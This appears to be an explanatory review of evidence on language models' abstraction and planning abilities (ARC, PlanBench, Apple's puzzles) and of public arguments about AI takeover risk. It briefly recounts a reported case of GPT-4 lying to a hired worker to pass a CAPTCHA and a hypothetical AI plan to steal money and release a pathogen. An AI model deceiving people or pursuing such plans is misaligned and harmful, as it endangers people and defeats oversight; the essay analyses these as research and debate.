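Both kinds of test belong to a wider argument about whether language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys this argument. Some researchers it discusses deny outright that the models could understand, while others cite the models' fluency and breadth as evidence that they do.

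Mitchell and Krakauer do not side with either camp. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a later paper on how to define understanding, reports that their survey offers no definition of its own. They conclude that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that machines may have a mode unlike ours. This position is weaker than the one people often attributed to Mitchell. A system with a different kind of understanding could still be very capable, so her view on this question does not by itself support premise 2.

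### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

Beger and colleagues reran ConceptARC with three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and with GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. Each solver had only one guess this time, so the researchers counted only the first guesses of the people in the 2023 study, which lowered the human score from 91% to 73%.

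| Solver | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested |
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0.2% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people who saw them as pictures, and far higher than GPT-4o. Claude would have reached 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. So GPT-4 scored far below people on ConceptARC, but the best reasoning models two years later did not, at least when the puzzles came as text.

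On images, the 2025 models still did much worse than people, largely because they had trouble seeing the grids accurately. They often misjudged the grid's size, and o3 improved when it could run image-processing code. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40% versus 29% for o3), so the usual score, based on correct grids, understated their ability at abstraction.

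Scores on Chollet's own puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose over the same period. In 2023, language models solved roughly 10 to 12% of them in the studies that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed. The best program in the 2024 competition reached about 54% on a private set. A preview version of o3 then solved 76% of a different, semi-private set at its low-effort setting and 88% at high effort. People averaged 64% on a public set that was somewhat easier than the private one. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate the top models.

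Chollet and his colleagues have since released the harder ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved about 23% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles when Beger and colleagues ran it at medium effort. They chose that model and setting to test changed symbols, so the figure doesn't measure the best that models can do.

In that test, they replaced the digits that stand for colors with punctuation marks, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2. The digits are arbitrary labels, so swapping them doesn't change the puzzle. The table shows GPT-5.2's scores on two separate runs.

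| Puzzles | Digits | Punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77%, 81% | 63%, 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23%, 23% | 17%, 13% |

Beger and colleagues think GPT-5.2 adapted too closely to the standard number format in training. This is plausible because the puzzles are public, although punctuation could also be harder for a model for other reasons. GPT-5.2 still kept more than 80% of its ARC-AGI-1 score, while GPT-4 kept only about an eighth of its Blocksworld score after the misleading renaming. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model that keeps most of its score is not relying only on the familiar notation.

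### Right answers from unintended rules

In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that good performance across a concept's variations would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept in a generalizable way." By that standard, o3 did well on text. As a further test, Beger and colleagues had each model state its rule in words and sorted the rules into three classes: the intended rule, an unintended rule that also fits the examples, and a rule that does not fit them.

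Some of the unintended rules were strange. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colors, each coded as a number, and the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colors that appear least often, sort them by number and take the second smallest. This gave the right grid on the actual puzzle, but it can fail on other rows. In the row 3, 5, 8, each color appears once, so Claude's rule gives 5, which is also the middle color. In the row 5, 3, 8, the rule still gives 5, but the middle color is 3.

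About 27% of o3's correct answers on text came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Gemini's share was similar, and Claude's was about 19%. The researchers report about 7% for people. They conclude that accuracy on text overstates how well models have grasped the concepts.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks, partly because about 19% of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Of the rest, about 9% were unintended or incorrect. If all the missing and unclear rules had also been unintended or incorrect, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw colors instead of code numbers, so they couldn't have used a trick like Claude's. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use such tricks if they worked from numbers.

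It is also unclear whether the models found their answers using the rules they stated. The rules matched the grids in more than 90% of cases, so the models usually described their answers accurately, but they may have produced them another way. When the researchers ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model might give the intended rule for a puzzle on one run and a shortcut on the next.

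Even so, the 2025 study gives good evidence that models sometimes reach correct answers through shortcuts, which are rules that would fail on slightly different puzzles. The original score could not detect these shortcuts. The study also found that most of the models' correct answers came with the intended rule.

### Five uses of one rule

Mitchell's 2026 work develops the same objection. In *PotARCin*, she and her coauthors argue that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in several ways. After seeing a puzzle's examples, the model has to do the following, each in a fresh conversation:

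- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ran most models at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid on 84 to 89% of the puzzles. They passed all five of the new tests on about 47%, 58% and 38% of the puzzles, respectively. Kimi K2.5 produced the correct grid on 63% of the puzzles, compared with Claude's 88%, but did about as well as Claude on the five tests together.

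Passing five tests is harder than passing one, whatever the tests measure. A model with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. So the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given the same kind of test five times. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of its failures, which suggests unreliability more than the lack of a particular ability. Without the test of inventing a new pair, the two rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

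Beger, Yi and Mitchell also compared the models' programs with their other answers. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. But the figure is low almost by definition, because an answer that breaks the true rule will usually disagree with a correct program for that rule. A more informative figure would be how often a model that writes a correct program gets another answer wrong.

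The group also wrote 50 new puzzles, which the models could not have seen in training. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them. Two or three members of the research team tried each puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the correct grid. But nobody measured how often people pass all five tests, so the results show that the tests are hard for these models but not how far the models are from human ability.

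Mitchell still argues that a high ARC score does not by itself show that a model flexibly grasps the underlying rule. She and her coauthors say that ARC-AGI-1 should not count as fully solved in this sense. Their results support this claim, which is compatible with the rise in scores. But it is much narrower than the claim in 2023, when the models' low accuracy was the evidence that they lacked basic abstract reasoning.

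*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found that models were similarly unreliable on a larger set of puzzles. Mitchell is not an author, but two of her coauthors on the earlier studies are. The researchers built a generator that produced 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and they checked every puzzle by hand. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

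If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time. So it had apparently found a rule that worked throughout in many puzzles, while in others it had only part of the rule or made mistakes applying it. This test also lacked a human comparison, and the eight models did not include the strongest commercial ones.

The researchers also examined the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B computes internally as it reads a puzzle's examples. Pairs of puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tended to produce more similar numbers than pairs that required different ones. This was true in up to 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, and it mostly remained true when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model had therefore formed some general representation of these operations, although the study did not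 show that it uses this representation to solve the puzzles. This counts against the strongest form of the pattern-matching view, in which a model responds only to surface resemblance.

This kind of unreliability would matter for long plans. A model that applied a rule correctly 95% of the time, and never caught its mistakes, would get all of 20 steps right only about 36% of the time. A reasoning model might catch some of its mistakes.

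## Who concluded that takeover risk was low, and on what grounds?

Neither Kambhampati nor Mitchell seems to have seriously argued from these test results that an AI takeover is unlikely. Kambhampati came closest with a joke in a footnote to his 2024 essay. He recalls that his group's results on GPT-4 came out when anxiety about existential risk was at its height, so the group added a remark, which he calls tongue-in-cheek, that if GPT-4 ever goes rogue, "you can stymie it by throwing a simple planning problem at it". Even taken literally, the joke applies only to GPT-4. He then claims, seriously, only that nothing in the studies showed GPT-4 producing executable plans by itself. If he has made a serious argument about existential risk elsewhere, it is hard to find.

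Other people did conclude that takeover risk was low because models lacked certain abilities, and some reached the same conclusion for reasons that have little to do with planning.

### Mitchell's two debates

Mitchell has argued in at least two public debates that AI is not an existential risk. The first, probably in 2021, was a podcast with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was worried about machines that pursue a fixed objective and ignore everything else. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Mitchell replied that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term existential risk, because seven decades of work had shown AI research to be "so much harder than we thought".

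Mitchell also doubted that a very intelligent machine would take our wishes too literally, as in the story of Midas. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a forum post about the debate, describes her example of a machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task. She argued that this machine wouldn't be superintelligent, because it would lack common sense that even humans have, and that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we meant. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that writing down everything people care about as a single objective is very difficult. One reader of the post added that a machine might understand what its designers wanted and still not adopt it as its own goal, just as people can know what their parents wanted for them and choose something else.

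Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligent". Russell used it for the power to influence the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell used it for something closer to being helpful. Refusing to call a machine intelligent does not make it less powerful. Mitchell's argument also doesn't depend on machines being bad at planning, because she assumes a machine that can do enormous things and asks what it would do.

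The second debate took place in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the motion. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, supported it. The Hub, a Canadian publication, interviewed all four shortly before the debate.

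Mitchell gave several reasons in her interview. She said that current systems have no desires or agency of their own, and that layers of institutions and technology protect society against a sudden shock. Bad actors could misuse AI, but she did not believe it would give them a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity. She also saw no evidence that AI would soon become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. She declined to predict what AI would be like in 500 years.

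Mitchell came closest to discussing planning in the interview when she talked about news reports that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, and had lied to the worker about why. She looked into the story and concluded that GPT-4 could not access the web. A person had typed everything in and suggested using a hired worker. This resembles Kambhampati's Clever Hans complaint, that the human in the conversation often does the planning. Her findings are a good reason to distrust the story, but she presented it as an example of hype, not as evidence that no AI could make such a plan. Her research on abstraction might have supported her doubts about capability, but she did not mention it in the interview.

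Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023), who supported the motion, reports in the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* that the first figure given for agreement after the debate was 61%. The organizers later corrected it to 64%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the event's rules reward the side that gains votes. But the voting system had broken down at the end, and people had to vote by email. Nobody has published how many did, so the three-point shift could easily come from differences in who replied.

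### LeCun on language models and their successors

LeCun inferred low risk from missing abilities more openly than Mitchell did. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) reported in June that LeCun found the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In an interview with TIME on January 26, 2024, LeCun repeated that the idea was preposterous and said that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on", which is close to Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval.

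The following month, he compared language models unfavorably with cats, which he said can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent. According to the Observer's article, *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he argued that fear of powerful AI is largely imaginary because current technology is nowhere near human-level intelligence. In October 2024, he told the Wall Street Journal that the fears were "complete B.S." Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* reports that he listed planning as only one of four things that language models lack, along with persistent memory, reasoning and an understanding of the physical world.

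This argument covers only language models. LeCun was certain that AI would eventually reach human level by another route, and he was working on systems that could plan. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* describes his proposal for a "world model", a component that predicts the outcome of a series of actions. A classical planner makes this prediction with the function $\gamma$, which a person has to write out first. LeCun wants the system to learn that function instead.

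He therefore needed other reasons to be calm about future AI, which he gave to The Hub in 2023. He argued that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, which people could not have done in 1930 either, because turbojets did not exist yet. He said machines will have no desire to dominate anyone, because that desire comes from our evolution as a social species. If criminals have powerful AI, in his view, good people will have more powerful AI, because they are far more numerous and better funded. And if nobody can make such systems safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it."

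None of these reasons involves an inability to plan. LeCun expected the successors of language models to be more controllable and also able to reason and plan. He had a design for safe AI in mind but acknowledged that his group had not built it and did not know whether it would work. In his own interview, Tegmark disputed the claim about restraint, saying that commercial pressure had already led companies to connect powerful systems to the internet and teach them to code, despite safety researchers' warnings against both.

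LeCun also told The Hub that language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up brought them to human-level intelligence. He did not expect that to happen, and he bet that they would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. His reassurance about language models therefore depends heavily on their staying limited. Someone who accepted all his views and then learned that language models could plan and reason well would have to worry about them more, or trust that people would abandon them in time.

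Bengio accepted much of the same premise but drew the opposite conclusion. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he thought current systems lacked System 2, psychology's term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Kambhampati calls planning a System 2 task. But Bengio pointed out that many researchers were working on the missing ingredients and might find them within a few years, or might need decades. Even 20 years would have worried him, because society takes a long time to prepare, as it has with climate change. He and LeCun therefore disagreed about whether people would be able to control later systems, not about whether the models of 2023 could plan.

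### The Bath and Darmstadt study

In an August 2024 press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, the University of Bath stated that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity". The release reported on a paper by a team from Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024).

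The study concerns *emergent abilities*, which large models have, smaller ones lack, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then improve sharply. If new abilities can appear like this, a future model might unexpectedly be good at something dangerous, such as planning an attack.

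Lu and colleagues proposed a less alarming explanation. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt (*in-context learning*), and many have also had *instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The researchers suspected that larger models had become better at using this kind of help, rather than acquiring a separate new ability for each task.

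To test this, Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments with 18 models on 22 tasks. The models had between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. With instruction tuning and examples, the larger models showed the familiar jumps in performance. Without either, performance still jumped on only 2 of the 14 tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. For example, some had taken large models' ability to answer questions about social situations as a sign that the models understood such situations, but Lu and colleagues attributed this ability to in-context learning.

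This is decent evidence that the jumps depend on examples and instructions, but weaker evidence that the models cannot reason. A model with no examples and no instruction tuning may fail because it can't identify the task, in which case its score is little guide to what it could do if it understood the prompt. The writer who summarized the preprint on the forum LessWrong was similarly unsure how following instructions differs from having an ability. One of the study's authors replied that a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another may become excellent at it and still fail at other logical tasks, so success at a trained task does not show a general ability to reason. That is right, but it does not show that the models lack the general ability.

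The university's announcement went well beyond the study. The 2023 preprint reported "no evidence for the emergence of reasoning abilities" and added that this alleviated safety concerns. The press release said the models have "no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction". The study tested existing models, but the university predicted that larger ones would be highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. The university also called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", although the study covered only one source of danger, abilities that appear without warning.

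Darmstadt's version, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (Paradowski 2024), was more cautious. It stated that there was no evidence of general intelligent behavior, but the "(yet)" in the headline allows that this could change. Both universities quoted Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, as saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all." Some news coverage then dropped the restriction to language models. GZERO Media, in *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?*, wrote that "artificial intelligence doesn't actually pose an existential risk to humans".

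Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the study's co-author at Bath, made the stronger claim himself, as press officers had. In a policy post titled *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, he argues that in-context learning requires clear instructions and that the models therefore lack autonomy. He allows that "a completely different technology" might be dangerous one day, but sees no indication that this is likely or even possible. He also advises policymakers to concentrate on existing threats such as fake news.

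A critic on LessWrong thought the finding, if correct, should make people more worried. The critic argued that if a model's impressive abilities come from in-context learning, anyone can bring them out with a better prompt, and existing models may be able to do much more than they have shown so far. The co-author agreed that in-context learning was the only new ability the models displayed. He replied that it grows predictably with scale, so it gives no reason to expect unknown abilities such as deception or planning to appear with it.

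An ability that improves smoothly can still end up just as strong as one that appears suddenly, though people get more warning. The need for instructions doesn't offer much protection either. The co-author claimed only that there was no evidence that models could plan or reason beyond what their prompts told them to do, and a person or another program can prompt a model to make a plan. The study gives some reason not to expect a chatbot to start scheming unprompted, but it doesn't show a limit on how well a model could plan if told to.

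In January 2025, three of the same researchers followed up the study with *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters. A tuned model tended to do well on the same tasks that its untuned version did well on when given examples. The researchers infer that the original training data limits what both can do, but they stress that models extrapolate from this data and do not just recall it. The important question is then how far a model can extrapolate, which can't be determined from a correlation between two versions of a small model. The paper cites Kambhampati's group for the claim that the most advanced models, including OpenAI's o1, still fail at planning.

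Other evidence suggests that scale does more than improve recall. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, describes experiments on a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters. As the models grew, their answers followed the word patterns in their training data more closely on trivia questions but less closely on arithmetic word problems. The survey also covers reasoning models, which receive a kind of training that the Bath and Darmstadt experiments did not examine. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, one month after Bath's announcement.

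### Smith and Marcus

The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) argues in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* that there is no plausible way for a chatbot to kill everyone. He sets planning aside, writing that people often define general intelligence by a list of abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning, but then end up arguing about what those words mean.

Smith argues that no sensible person would let a chatbot's text decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that a terrorist who learned from a chatbot how to build a weapon could have found the same method by searching the literature. A chatbot might talk people into destroying themselves, he says, but cults and despots already do that, and if our safeguards can't withstand them then we are in trouble with or without AI. He also considers a scenario in which AI systems steal money from a bank, order proteins from a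 laboratory and pay someone to release a deadly bacterium. He objects that the models act only when a person prompts them and cannot use a banking system unless somebody builds them to. He does not object that a language model couldn't devise the plan, even though it has several steps that depend on one another.

That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but it describes how people were using the models more than what the models could do, and much of it does not apply to an agent with tools. Smith himself wrote that engineers might be able to build something more autonomous, and that a true general intelligence might kill us. Two of his readers complained that he was refuting a view almost nobody held. They said people who worried about AI safety saw language models as a sign of how fast the field was moving, and did not expect the current ones to end the world.

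Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of language models, told an interviewer in June 2023 that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Taipei Times, 2023). He did worry that companies were building systems "that we don't have very good control over", which he thought posed many risks, though perhaps not existential ones. He did not cite planning as a reason for either view.

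### Which conclusion each of them drew

The claim that language models cannot plan can support a conclusion about the models available at the time, about all language models, or about AI in general. The table groups the positions by which of these they cover.

| Who | Conclusion about risk | Main grounds | Role of planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhampati, 2024 | Models of the day (GPT-4), as a joke | Failure on planning problems | All of it |
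| Mitchell, about 2021 and 2023 | AI in general, for the near future | Superintelligence is far off; no agency; society is resilient | Almost none |
| LeCun on language models, 2023–2024 | Language models as a kind | No memory, reasoning, planning or grasp of the physical world | One of four missing abilities |
| LeCun on later AI, 2023 | AI in general | Engineers will make it safe or not build it | None; he expects it to plan |
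| University of Bath and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024 | Language models as a kind | New abilities come from in-context learning | One of the feared abilities, but not the focus of the tests |
| Smith, 2023 | Language models as a kind | No autonomy and no plausible mechanism | Set aside |
| Marcus, 2023 | AI in general, but only "for now" | Extinction scenarios are too vague | None |

Gurevych fits none of the three, because she claimed only that there was no evidence for the particular thinking skills that people feared. LeCun and Tayyar Madabushi come closest to arguing that the risk is low because language models cannot plan, and both apply the argument to language models as a class. A later language model that plans well would therefore weaken their reassurance, but not Mitchell's point about society's resilience. Nobody in the table reached a conclusion about AI in general by arguing that AI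 cannot plan.

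## How did reasoning models do on planning tests?

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. About a week later, Valmeekam and colleagues reported its results on the 600 problems they had given to earlier models.

### o1-preview on PlanBench

| Problems | Number | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% |
| Renamed with misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
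| Renamed with random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Plain, shortest plan 20 to 40 actions | 110 | 23.6% |

No ordinary model had reached 5% on the misleading words, so o1-preview's 52.8% clearly broke from what Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval predicted. The group had made the random strings in case the misleading words had leaked into o1-preview's training data. o1-preview scored lower on the strings, which may mean that some of the misleading words had leaked or that the strings were harder to work with, but it still solved 224 of the random-string problems.

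o1-preview's performance fell quickly on longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. In one example, six blocks stood in a single tower, in the order A, C, E, F, B, D from bottom to top. The goal was a tower in the order E, F, A, C, B, D. o1-preview's plan had 22 actions. It put D on the table, picked up B, and then tried to stack B on C, as the goal required, while E was still on C. This made the fourth action impossible. If o1-preview had put B on the table instead and left out the next two actions, the rest of its plan would have worked, and its 20 actions would have been the fewest possible.

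The group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal, such as that C is on D and D is on C. OpenAI had claimed when it launched o1 that the model could now recognize unsolvable problems. o1-preview recognized 27% of the impossible problems, returned an empty plan for 19%, and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54%. In one case it argued that a goal condition should count because it had been true at some point during the plan. With random strings, it recognized only 16% of the impossible problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

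o1-preview was expensive as well. Every 100 problems cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. It took about 40 seconds on a plain problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings. Fast Downward, which had solved every problem in a fraction of a second, cost almost nothing to run on a personal computer.

Valmeekam and colleagues called the results a "quantum improvement" but concluded that the gains were "not general or robust". They also no longer called the new model a retriever, and suggested that OpenAI had trained it as an "approximate reasoner". So the first half of their title, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, refers only to ordinary language models. LRM stands for "large reasoning model". Their verdict on robustness was fair, although o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how much it could write before answering, which may have lowered its scores.

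### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a group at Apple argued that reasoning models had a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make gradually larger without changing the rules. One was a version of Blocksworld. The others were:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves them all to another peg, one at a time, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
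- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the solver has to swap the two colors by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. An actor can never be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The Tower of Hanoi has a well-known recipe. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the $n-1$ disks on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then $M(1)=1$ and

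$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Five disks therefore take 31 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning phase, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions were clearly ahead. On the largest, both scored about zero. The researchers called this drop a collapse, and in the Tower of Hanoi it began at seven or eight disks.

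As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it usually had room for much more. Models that were given the algorithm still failed at about the same size. The length of the solution also predicted failure poorly. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, an explanation much like Kambhampati's. They concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

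### Which replies to Apple hold up

The quickest reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that $N$ pairs can cross in a boat for $k$ people only if $k \ge 4$ or $N \le 2k-1$. Apple's boat held three people in the larger puzzles, so at most five pairs could cross. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

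This criticism is correct, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves those puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues say they did this because puzzles of that size need a larger boat and so have a different structure. That explanation understates the problem, which is that the models were marked on impossible puzzles. But the criticism does not apply to the models' failures on puzzles with three pairs, which can be solved.

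Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits before they could finish their answers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, while Claude's limit was 64,000. The objection therefore holds for 13 disks or more, and Apple removed those puzzles too. It doesn't explain why models failed at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit, and suggested that they deliberately stopped early. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and stopping early to save space would not explain a wrong move before that point.

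Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, suggest that small errors add up. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would still have only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves that 13 disks require. So accuracy can fall to almost nothing without any sudden loss of ability, which is a good reason to be careful with the word "collapse". But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. One mistake every 40 moves would explain the failures at eight disks, but it would also make a model fail more than half of the five-disk puzzles, which Claude almost always solved. Claude's errors must have become more frequent as the puzzles grew.

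Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than the solution itself. They nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The models evidently knew the recipe, perhaps from memory, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Apple's experiment also suggests that they did not fail for lack of the recipe, because giving it to them changed nothing. Both sides' evidence therefore suggests that the models could not carry out a long procedure step by step. That is a real limitation, but it is different from being unable to find a plan, because once you know the recipe for the Tower of Hanoi, you never have to choose between moves.

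In Blocksworld, where the solver does have to choose, Apple's prompt asked for the *shortest* solution, which is NP-hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen points out that a model following the instructions would have been working on a harder problem than the one Apple was marking.

The dispute about tools is harder to settle. Apple did not let the models write and run code. Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Without tools, it failed even with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it simulated the moves from its first method, found that they failed, and switched to a method that solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. GPT-4o also had Python and solved the puzzles with up to five pairs, but with 20 pairs it gave an invalid answer and did not detect the error.

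Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown that they understand calculus. That is a reasonable defense of their experiment, but people worried about a takeover care about what a whole system can do, including what it can do with tools such as Python. Khan and colleagues' evidence is only a handful of sessions with two models, but it shows that a model can fail Apple's test and solve much larger versions of the same puzzle once it has ordinary tools.

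The replies show that Apple overstated the case for a fundamental barrier, but they don't account for the failures on small, solvable puzzles. In early 2025, reasoning models without tools were still unreliable at long sequences of moves.

### Competition problems

Corrêa and colleagues tested more recent models on much harder problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench, and some plans contained more than 1,000 actions.

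The models received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The best, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 of the 360 tasks. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

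| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
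| Sokoban (push boxes into place) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, but its lead depends on Childsnack, where it solved 21 more. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repeated patterns of actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. So "rivals the best planners", as the paper's title puts it, is a fairer description than "beats them", though even rivaling them would have been hard to believe in 2023.

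Older models did far worse on the same tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning OpenAI model from April 2025, solved 20 standard tasks and no renamed ones. GPT-5 came out four months later, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute its much higher score to its training on problems that require reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 standard tasks and 93 renamed ones.

Renaming still lowered the scores of all these reasoning models, but the newest one lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its score, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. GPT-4 had lost nearly 90% on PlanBench, though that test used different problems and misleading words.

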